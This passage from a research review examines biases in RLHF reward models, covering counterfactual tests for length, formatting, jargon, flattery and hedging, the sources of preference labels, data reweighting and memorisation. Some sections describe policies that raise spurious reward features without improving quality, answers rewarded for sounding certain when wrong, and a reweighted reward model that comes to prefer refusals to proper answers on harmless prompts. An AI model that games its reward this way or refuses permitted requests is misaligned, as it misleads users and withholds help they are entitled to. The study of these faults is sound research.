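Leaving out the pairs that the reward model got wrong before any edits separates bias from ordinary mistakes. Among seven reward models, the sensitivity rate ranged from 12.5% to 38.2% for length and from 20.4% to 50.2% for formatting. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 had almost identical accuracy on the unedited pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but their overall sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

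The measure can overstate a bias, since it counts only changes for the worse. The edits turned 288 of the Skywork model's correct judgements into wrong ones, but also turned 243 wrong ones into correct ones. Its accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.056). Some of the judgements may therefore have changed because the scores were close and any rewording would have changed them.

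The gender and race tests have a different weakness. They add a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer and leave the other unchanged. A reward model might reasonably mark down any chatbot answer that opens with an irrelevant personal statement. Without a control such as "I am a teacher", it is unclear whether the mention of gender caused the lower score.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, test five reward models on JudgeBiasBench, on the Hard comparisons from RM-Bench, and on Arena-StyleConflict, which they built from votes on Arena. Before any correction, accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%. The name suggests that voters in these comparisons chose the response with the less appealing style, which would explain the low accuracy. A reward model that shared the average voter's taste for formatting would do badly here because the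 voters chose against that taste.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests language models that act as judges for seven biases, using 500 examples for each. Its formatting test makes wrong answers look better and right ones look worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks its own benchmark for the same problem by training a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using style features alone. It also paraphrases every answer and finds that the reward models' preferences persist.

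### Scoring a DPO model

All of these tests also work on a DPO model, with its implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), as the score. The tester runs the answer through the trained policy and the reference policy, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each, subtracts the reference policy's total from the trained policy's, and multiplies by β. The exact formula has another term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when the tester compares two answers to the same prompt.

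Suppose a plain answer has a total log-probability of −120 under the policy and −118 under the reference, and its bulleted version has −150 and −155. With β at 0.1, the plain version scores −0.2 and the bulleted one +0.5. The bulleted version scores 0.7 higher because training made it more probable, even though the policy is still much less likely to write that exact text. The tester can use these scores directly in the formulas for accuracy, skew or RATE.

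The calculation needs the reference policy, which developers don't always release. Using the policy's probabilities alone is a poor substitute, because every extra token lowers the total, so long answers almost always score lower. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on DPO models trained on four preference datasets. Average accuracy on RM-Bench was between 57.5% and 62.1% with the reference policy, and between 44.6% and 54.4% without it.

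With the reference model, the DPO models also beat ordinary reward models trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points. But the implicit reward models that Razin and colleagues tested did worse than ordinary ones on paraphrases. The two studies used different models and data, and RM-Bench mixes changes of style with hard questions about facts, code and mathematics, so neither kind of reward model is reliably better.

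### Looking for faults nobody has named

Counterfactual pairs can only test a feature that someone has thought of. Three other methods cast a wider net.

The first method examines the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer inside the reward model, just before the final layer converts it into a single score. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce MRMBench, which tests whether those numbers contain information about harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze the reward model and train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a human label from the numbers, such as whether the answer is succinct or verbose.

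A probe on FsfairX classified verbosity correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a probe on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has had no reward training. So most of the information was already in the language model, and finding it in FsfairX doesn't show that FsfairX uses it, because the final layer may give it a large weight or none. BTRM was more easily misled by style than FsfairX on RM-Bench, even though its verbosity probe was less accurate, at 74.3%. Probes are more useful for locating a feature once a test of the scores has shown that it matters. Some researchers then use them to remove the bias.

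Testers can score every possible one-token answer without first listing features to test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the search for "the greatest thing ever" in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* and ran it on ten reward models, with vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. They found that the models tended to overvalue common tokens. They also found that references to some groups, including gay, Black and Jewish people, scored systematically low, a fault few testers would have looked for. One model put "blacks" among its worst answers, near "killers" and "massacres".

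They suggest that training against harmful content may be responsible, since such words often appear in hateful text. A low score for a single word gives the tester a good reason to write a paragraph about Jewish history, swap the group for another and compare the scores, but it doesn't prove that the model would mark the original paragraph down.

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for full-length answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A failure is a changed answer that is still clearly good but scores below the rejected answer in the preference pair, or is still clearly bad but scores above the chosen one. To find the first kind, the search starts with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search picks among them, favoring those that give the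 text so far a low reward-model score. Another term in the calculation is meant to keep the text fluent. To find the second kind, the search uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and looks for high scores.

They tested this search on two safety datasets, using Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the good answers were still good and the bad ones still bad. On good answers, it found failures more effectively than making random changes or asking a language model to vary particular attributes. On bad answers, it did about as well as those methods. The search finds individual mistakes, but somebody still has to work out what they have in common. It may also find strange sentences that no trained policy would write.

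*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to automate the search for what a reward model is responding to. It trains a language model to compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and propose what explains the difference, without giving it a list of features to choose from. It then tests each proposal on counterfactual pairs.

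## How can one tell whether the fault was already in the preference data?

Once a test shows that a reward model favours a feature, a developer can check whether the training labels favoured it too. The usual method is to take the training pairs in which only one answer has the feature and count how often that answer won. If it won 50% of the time, the labels don't favour or disfavour the feature overall.

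Preference labels often favor longer answers, and this isn't necessarily a mistake. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), picking the longer answer matches about 57% of the labels from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often like detailed answers, which tend to be longer. The share of labels that favor the longer answer therefore can't show whether people preferred the detail or the length itself.

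The developer therefore needs a third measurement, in which fresh human judges compare the same counterfactual pairs that the reward model scored. If the labels and the reward model favour jargon but the fresh judges reject it, the reward model probably learned from the data a preference that people don't have. If all three favour lists, the reward model has learned something that people like, and a developer who wants fewer lists has to decide whether to follow the judges' taste or their own.

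### Five features and four reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* makes this comparison for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. The researchers tested four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on version 0.2 of Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs.

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions, had GPT-4o answer them, and used RATE's double rewriting to make a pair of answers to each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The flattery questions stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Most of the vagueness questions were research questions about language processing, for which a vague answer is clearly bad. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment.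 To see what the labels favoured, the researchers looked for the same features in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs.

The percentages below are the share of pairs in which the answer with more of the feature won.

| Feature | Training labels | Reward models | Fresh judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | About the same as the reward models |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Length | Correlation close to the fresh judges' | 60.1% | 33.7% |
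| Vagueness | Correlation close to the fresh judges' | About 61% | Much lower |
| Flattery | Correlation close to the fresh judges' | Slightly below the fresh judges | About 50% |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges on 39.4% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the option with more of a feature (correlation −0.12), while the reward models tended to choose it (correlation +0.36).

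Those averages combine very different results. The reward models strongly preferred lists, and people mostly shared that preference. The two disagreed on only 12.6% of the structure pairs. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, so the reward models matched people's choices slightly less often than a coin toss would have. A developer who looked only at the reward models' skew would have picked structure as the worst problem and might have missed jargon, since the 47.5% figure for jargon looks almost neutral.

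Jargon is the best candidate for a fault that was already in the data. The labels slightly favoured it, at 54.4%, while fresh judges rejected it in four pairs out of five. Technical language may go with expertise in ordinary training pairs, and a reward model that learned to value it would err when both versions show the same expertise. The label evidence is thin, though, because 54.4% could be chance if fewer than about 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon. The rewriting instructions also asked for one version for a technically proficient audience and one for non-experts. The judges were crowdworkers reading everyday questions, and specialists might have chosen differently.

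The faults involving length and vagueness seem to come from the training of the reward model. The labels were related to these features in about the same way as the fresh judges' choices, yet the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in only 33.7%. The source of the flattery fault is harder to identify because the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of individual pairs.

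### How far to trust the comparison

The shares for labels and reward models measure different things. Suppose annotators pick the structured answer 65.5% of the time when everything else is equal. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score the structured answer 0.64 points higher in every pair, so its skew would be 100% without exaggerating the annotators' preference. Taking the majority of three human votes has a similar but smaller effect, turning a 65.5% preference in each annotator into about 72.5%.

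The gap between 65.5% and 89.5% for structure doesn't show that the reward models amplified the preference in the labels. To test for amplification, a developer can convert each difference in score into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and average the results. Differences in direction are safer evidence, because sharpening can't turn a preference for short answers into a preference for long ones.

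The human verdicts on single pairs are also unreliable for some features. The researchers give an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a split vote as two-thirds. The score for length was 71.9%, so only about one pair in six had a unanimous verdict. Judges could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. When votes are this divided, even an excellent reward model would disagree with the majority fairly often. The overall skew in human preferences is more reliable. People preferred the longer version in only 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, which is too far below half to be explained by chance.

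Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers did the judging for it themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge, and they had already defined vagueness as a defect. Independent specialists would make a better benchmark.

### Who labelled the training data?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* treats the Skywork labels as human preferences. Most of them came from a reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they assembled the collection from seven existing datasets. Version 0.2 dropped about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, which leaves roughly these numbers:

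| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 54,578 | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 11% |
| People's ratings of helpfulness | 7,221 | 9% |
| A rule about when to refuse | 6,709 | 9% |

For the largest group, a Llama model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the pair consists of the answers ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. For the last group, Liu, Zeng and colleagues list the annotators as human, but the preferences came from a rule that preferred refusals for harmful prompts and answers for harmless ones. Only about one label in eleven comes from people rating how good an answer was.

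The 65.5% for structure may therefore reflect ArmoRM's preferences more than people's. The data may still be at fault, since the four reward models were trained on these labels. But if ArmoRM favours jargon, the developer has to run the same comparison on ArmoRM's own training data to look for the source. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had some warning that ArmoRM's scores were unreliable. It often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, and they manually lowered the smaller model's scores when selecting pairs.

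Calculating the label share separately for each kind of labeller would be an easy improvement. The 7,221 pairs with human ratings should be enough to show whether people's labels also favoured lists and jargon.

### Changing the data and training again

A correlation between labels and scores may be a coincidence. A developer can test whether the labels affect the scores by altering the data, retraining the reward model and repeating the measurement.

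*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tried this by adding data. It took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, producing, for instance, a plain preferred answer beside a rejected one full of jargon. It then fine-tuned the existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, with some extra examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon.

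| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. Disagreement rose for structure and flattery. These increases are small enough to be noise, but they make sense because, even before the training against those features, the reward models hadn't favored them more than people did. A developer who had seen only the 89.5% skew would have expected this training to help, which is a good reason to consult new judges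 before correcting a bias.

The retraining shows that a few hundred pairs can weaken a preference, but not where the preference came from. Extra pairs against jargon could weaken a preference for it whether the reward model learned that preference from bad labels or inherited it from its language model. Showing that the original data was at fault requires an experiment that changes that data.

*Patterning in Practice* does this with the same Skywork collection and a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers first estimate how each of 74,508 training pairs affects the reward model's errors on RM-Bench. They make many slightly altered copies of the trained model and look at how two losses vary from copy to copy: the loss on a training pair z and the loss on part of the benchmark. The pair's susceptibility is

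susceptibility of φ to z = −Cov(φ, loss on z − average training loss)

where φ is the benchmark loss. Suppose the copies that fit pair z unusually well tend to do badly on the Hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the richer style. The susceptibility is then positive, and giving z more weight in training should make the reward model worse on Hard.

Each preference pair starts with a weight of 1. The researchers next solve for new weights, as close to equal as possible, that should raise the loss on the Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard. If a pair's new weight is negative, as it was for 5.3% of pairs, they swap the chosen and rejected answers. Then they retrain the reward model from the same starting point.

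Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. On Normal, where the two answers have the same style, it fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%. So the new reward model relied less on style but was no better at spotting errors. The gain on Hard also varied widely by subject. Accuracy more than doubled on chat questions, from 29.9% to 65.9%, but stayed at about 29% on code.

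The weights help to show which data mattered. Pairs in which the chosen answer was longer tended to get less weight, but the correlation was weak (about −0.23). When the researchers weighted pairs by length alone, the reward model overcorrected, becoming more accurate on Hard than on Easy, and lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2. This may help reconcile the experiment with the label comparison above, since labels can show little overall preference for length and still include groups of pairs that teach it. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) suggests something similar, because its reward models kept a length bias even when trained on data balanced for length.

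The researchers traced one side effect of the reweighting to a particular group of training pairs. The reweighted reward model often preferred a refusal to a proper answer when the prompt was harmless, and its accuracy on the Easy version of these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers suspected 2,112 pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal, because discouraging length would also discourage those answers. The average weight of these pairs had dropped to 0.27. When the researchers set only these weights back to 1 and trained again, the fall in accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on Hard remained.

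The same weights worked about as well on other sizes of Gemma 2, adding 16.0 points on Hard for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for the 27-billion-parameter model. On Llama 3.1 8B they added only 2.8 points, which could be chance. If the bias were a property of the data alone, Llama should have benefited about as much. More likely, the bias depends on both the pairs and what a given language model learns from them.

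The size of the gains is uncertain because neither benchmark was an independent test. The researchers used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The method also requires a lot of computation. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of processing on Nvidia B200 chips, before any retraining.

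### Finding features that nobody listed

All of these comparisons begin with a feature that someone already suspects, such as length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, search the preference data for candidate features automatically. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model names each feature after reading examples of it; one name might be "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

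The method separates what a dataset could reveal about preferences from what its annotators preferred. The first depends on how the paired answers differ, so developers can check it before they pay for any labels. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but their answers vary in different ways. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and they mostly differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, and these differ more in what they recommend.

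Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Formatting mattered even with length held constant. On Arena, Markdown raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. On Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. But Community Alignment's annotators differed more on this preference than on any other. An estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs, and a single reward model that follows the majority will serve them badly. This split fits the broad agreement about structure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and also explains why complaints about bullet points persist.

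Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and Arena data but less likely in HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. A developer who merged these sources might find that about half the labels favoured the joking answer and conclude that the data were neutral, although the reward model would be learning from contradictory examples.

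In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues think this was because sustainability had little to do with those prompts. Even if every label was reasonable, a reward model trained on them could learn to penalize the topic on prompts where it matters.

These are correlations, like the label share. The named features also achieve only about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing on the same labels, so some of what annotators respond to remains unnamed. Annotators' own explanations give the names some independent support. Where annotators had explained their choices, the explanation matched at least one of the features active in that pair 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse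 Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that prompts a language model to extract principles from preference data.

The most direct test used votes from Arena. In that data, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because voters chose a harmful answer over an appropriate refusal. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. The reward model had the same bias as the suspect labels, and reversing those labels removed much of the problem.

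### What the annotators were asked to do

Whether the Arena votes were wrong depends on what they were for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles annotators can play. They can stand in for the developers, applying the developers' standards to cases the developers have no time to judge. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority of their own, as representatives of the public. If Arena's users are standing in for the developers, the developers can correct votes against refusals as mistakes. If the votes are evidence of what the users want, they may be accurate. If the users have authority, developers who reverse their votes are overruling them.

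Coyne argues that developers often leave the annotators' role unstated, and that instructions can push annotators towards one role or another. An annotator asked "Which best fits company policy?" has to judge as the company would, while one asked whether most people would find an answer offensive has to estimate public opinion. The role also affects quality control, because agreement between annotators is a sensible check if they are all applying one standard, but a poor one if the aim is to record how much people differ.

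Coyne's argument is about how labels ought to work, and it is supported by survey research showing that small changes in wording alter people's answers. Coyne doesn't measure how much an unclear instruction shifts a reward model. One could settle this fairly cheaply by giving the same pairs to randomly assigned groups with different instructions and comparing how often each group picks the longer answer.

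There is direct evidence that some labels don't reflect stable preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and tended in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that change might have occurred because the removed annotators also held different views from the rest. Either way, a developer could get a noticeably different reward model by changing the rule for whose labels to keep.

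### Could the annotators' condition matter?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Nobody has yet measured this effect in preference labels. If a fraction f of the labels come from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ.

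In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points. An even choice then becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting answer, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly scores that answer 0.12 points higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of writing it would rise by a factor of about 3.3.

Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the shift, because the errors are in the same direction. Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

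The arithmetic is sound, but the values of f, δ and the correlation are invented. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank answers. An outsider could not infer the effect from a chatbot's warm tone either, because its developer may have wanted that tone. The clearest test would be to track individual annotators over time and check whether their choices drift as they read more distressing material, controlling for changes in the prompts and instructions. That requires annotator identities and work histories, which companies rarely release.

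Comparing the labels with fresh judgements could miss a fault in the preference data. Judges hired from the same supplier, working the same shifts under the same instructions, might share any bias the original annotators had, and the labels would then appear to match what people want.

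## Which faults arise in the reward model itself?

A reward model can go wrong even when every label records what people really want. The labels show only which answer won, and many scoring rules usually fit those choices. The rule the reward model learns depends partly on which features are easiest to learn and partly on the language model it is built on.

### Many scoring rules fit the same labels

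Suppose that in every training pair the winning answer is both longer and more complete, and that a reward model gives it *a* points for completeness and *b* points for length. The loss then depends only on *a* + *b*. If the sum is 2, the loss is 0.13 whether all the points are for completeness or all are for length. The two models differ only when someone pads an answer without making it more complete. The model that rewards only completeness scores both versions the same, while the one that rewards only length scores the padded version two points higher, which predicts that people would choose it 88% of the time.

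More pairs of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, but pairs in which the shorter answer was more complete would. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format or refusals but not about subtle truthfulness.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as a mixture:

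r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the answer's true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to favor, and α is between 0 and 1. If q and s rise and fall together in the training data, accuracy on similar data is a poor guide to α. A policy trained against the reward r can then increase s without increasing q, and the paper constructs a case in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

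Experiments suggest that preference labels do not fully determine what a reward model learns. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data but disagreed on other data. They disagreed most when their underlying language models came from pretraining runs with different random seeds.

Labels from many people add another ambiguity. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, 60% of annotators may always prefer it, or every annotator may prefer it 60% of the time. An ordinary reward model gives one score for everybody, so it would treat the two cases alike. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a proof that yes-or-no preferences can't identify a mixture of reward functions without further context.

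### Rules and memorised exceptions

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined which rules reward models learn and which pairs they have to memorise. For each preference pair they estimated

memorisation = P(correct | pair in the training data) − P(correct | pair held out)

The researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 of them and held out from the other five. They did this for PRISM and for the English part of Community Alignment, starting from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A pair's score is how much training on it raises the probability that a reward model judges it correctly. For example, a pair scores 0.5 if that probability is 0.9 with training on the pair and 0.4 without. The researchers then looked for features of the answers and annotators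 that predicted a pair's score.

The reward models seemed to learn a general preference for longer answers. They tended to do well on pairs they hadn't seen when the longer or more complex answer had won, but depended much more on having trained on the pair when the simpler answer had won. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some where the winning answer was a single word. Similarly, the reward models generalised easily to pairs where the winning answer complied with a request, but memorised those where a refusal had won.

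The labels contained evidence against a blanket preference for length, so they may not fully explain the reward models' bias towards longer responses. The models could fit that evidence as exceptions and still favour length on new prompts. Accuracy on the training pairs would not reveal this problem.

The reward models also learned details of how each dataset was built. In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote each answer was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models gave higher scores to answers from certain language models, broadly the ones people preferred, and had to memorise the pairs in which one of those models lost. In Community Alignment, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs from annotators with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators joined in a second recruitment wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues treat the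 wave as an artefact that the reward models memorised. But the wave was meant to recruit people with less education, so the effect could also reflect a real difference in their preferences.

Third, the researchers found that memorisation occurred mostly on easy pairs, where the annotator had strongly preferred one answer. They argue that a reward model should learn general rules for easy cases and memorise the difficult ones. For PRISM, the training loss may have caused some of this, because it included the size of each annotator's preference. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

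All of these results come from reward models that the researchers deliberately overtrained. They made three passes through the data, although performance on held-out data was best after one. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but both models are small by current standards. The features also predict memorisation but may not cause it.

### Scoring a solution without the question

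Features other than length can also stand in for quality. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for mathematics by deleting or changing parts of their input. Developers had trained these models on whether solutions were correct rather than on people's preferences, so the results apply to ordinary RLHF only by analogy.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved an average of 24.8% of the problems on four benchmarks. The average rose to 35.2% when the model made eight attempts at each problem and a reward model chose one. It was still 32.2% when the researchers deleted the question, so that the reward model saw only the solutions. It fell to 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection, when they paired the solutions with questions from other problems.

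About 70% of the reward model's benefit remained without the question, but the model did detect when the question and the solution disagreed. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models reward internal consistency and don't check whether the reasoning follows from the problem. That may be too strong, because a written solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a careful human could also find many arithmetic errors without seeing the question. The researchers report an even smaller loss for a stronger Qwen model, from 66.5% to 66.1%, but there was little to lose because choosing among 16 attempts had only raised its score from 64.4% to 66.5%.

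Deleting all the steps and leaving only the final answer changed the scores more than any other deletion, including deleting the question. Removing steps from a solution is therefore a poor way to compare short and long answers, because the score may change for reasons unrelated to length.

### What the language model passes on

When the labels don't determine how a reward model should rank two answers, the ranking can depend on the model it was built on. Christian and colleagues extended the "Love" and "Freedom" example to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. They used word lists from psychology for two kinds of value, "agency" (words such as success and ability) and "communion" (words such as friends and family). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question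 was about the worst thing instead of the best, so the models weren't just giving higher scores to familiar words.

These ten models also differed in their training data, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. On another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the difference, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from both other models after training on 100,000 pairs.

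Some published reward models still had the Llama–Gemma difference after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that preserves the language model's ability to write, which may have preserved its values too. It is hard to say how much the method contributed without comparing these models to a version trained in the ordinary way on the same data.

Few preference pairs involve questions about the greatest thing ever, so the labels may contain no information about love and freedom. Inheritance is then a form of the same ambiguity as before, with the language model determining whatever the comparisons leave out. A developer can check for it fairly easily by training two reward models on the same labels, starting from different language models, and testing both. If the reward models agree, the labels are a more likely source, though the two language models may have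 learned the same habit from similar text.

### Older and newer reward models disagree about length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026). Three are second-generation Skywork models, two built on Qwen and one on Llama. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is also built on Llama. The fifth is an older model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

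The length test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Llama model tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The Llama model then rewrote each correct solution to be two or three times as long, averaging 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and with the verbose correct one. If length didn't matter, a reward model would prefer the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

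| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers verbose correct solution | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about the same length, so its 83.7% comes almost entirely from a preference for longer text. A benchmark in which the correct answers were longer would have made it look competent. The four newer models had the opposite fault and often preferred a wrong solution to a correct one that explained too much.

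Some of the penalty may come from the rewriting rather than the length. The rewriting could have introduced mistakes or clumsy sentences, which a reward model would be right to mark down, and the incorrect solutions hadn't been rewritten. Rewriting the long solutions back to their original length, as RATE does, would help to separate the two effects.

The newer models also don't penalise length everywhere. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 ordinary answers to each of several hundred prompts and measured the correlation between reward and length within each prompt. On GSM8K, it was close to zero for all four newer models and 0.30 for DeBERTa. On general instructions, it was slightly positive for the three Skywork models (0.07 to 0.13) and slightly negative for AllenAI's (−0.06). So Skywork-Llama-8B mildly favours longer answers to general instructions, though it gives lower scores to heavily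 padded arithmetic.

A developer whose policy writes too much therefore can't assume that the reward model is the cause. That was a reasonable first guess for a model like DeBERTa, but a newer reward model may be neutral on length or even favour shorter answers, and the wordiness could then come from the starting model or the objective. The test also has to use the kind of answer that the policy writes, because padding could raise the reward for one kind of answer, such as arithmetic, and lower it for another, such as general advice, or the reverse.

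Fein and colleagues think the newer models overcorrect because their developers curated the data to remove a preference for length. The results fit this explanation, since all three Skywork models penalise the verbose solutions despite being built on different language models, while the two models built on Llama 3.1 8B lose very different amounts. But the study didn't examine the labels. If the curated pairs favoured brevity even at the expense of accuracy, the fault would be in the data.

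### Uncertainty, position and familiar styles

In a test on four sets of questions, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The fall was smallest for DeBERTa, at 9.4 points, and largest for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, at 30.6.

Some penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, because hedging makes the answer less useful. The penalty is harder to defend when the answer is wrong, since doubt should then help the reader. On multiple-choice arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the unhedged version only 0.7% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would be rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

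All five reward models were also biased towards some positions in a list of options, so their accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared. The bias was most severe in DeBERTa. It may matter less in practice, since developers seldom train reward models on multiple-choice questions.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models are sensitive to the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in either direction, but some were much stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

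This agrees with PRISM's finding that reward models learn to recognise whose writing tends to win. The effect doesn't seem to be simply a preference for text like the underlying language model's, because Skywork-Qwen-0.6B slightly disfavoured text typical of its own base. The test also didn't hold quality constant, so answers that resemble a good model's writing may score well because they are good.

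### Which biases could a linear probe remove?

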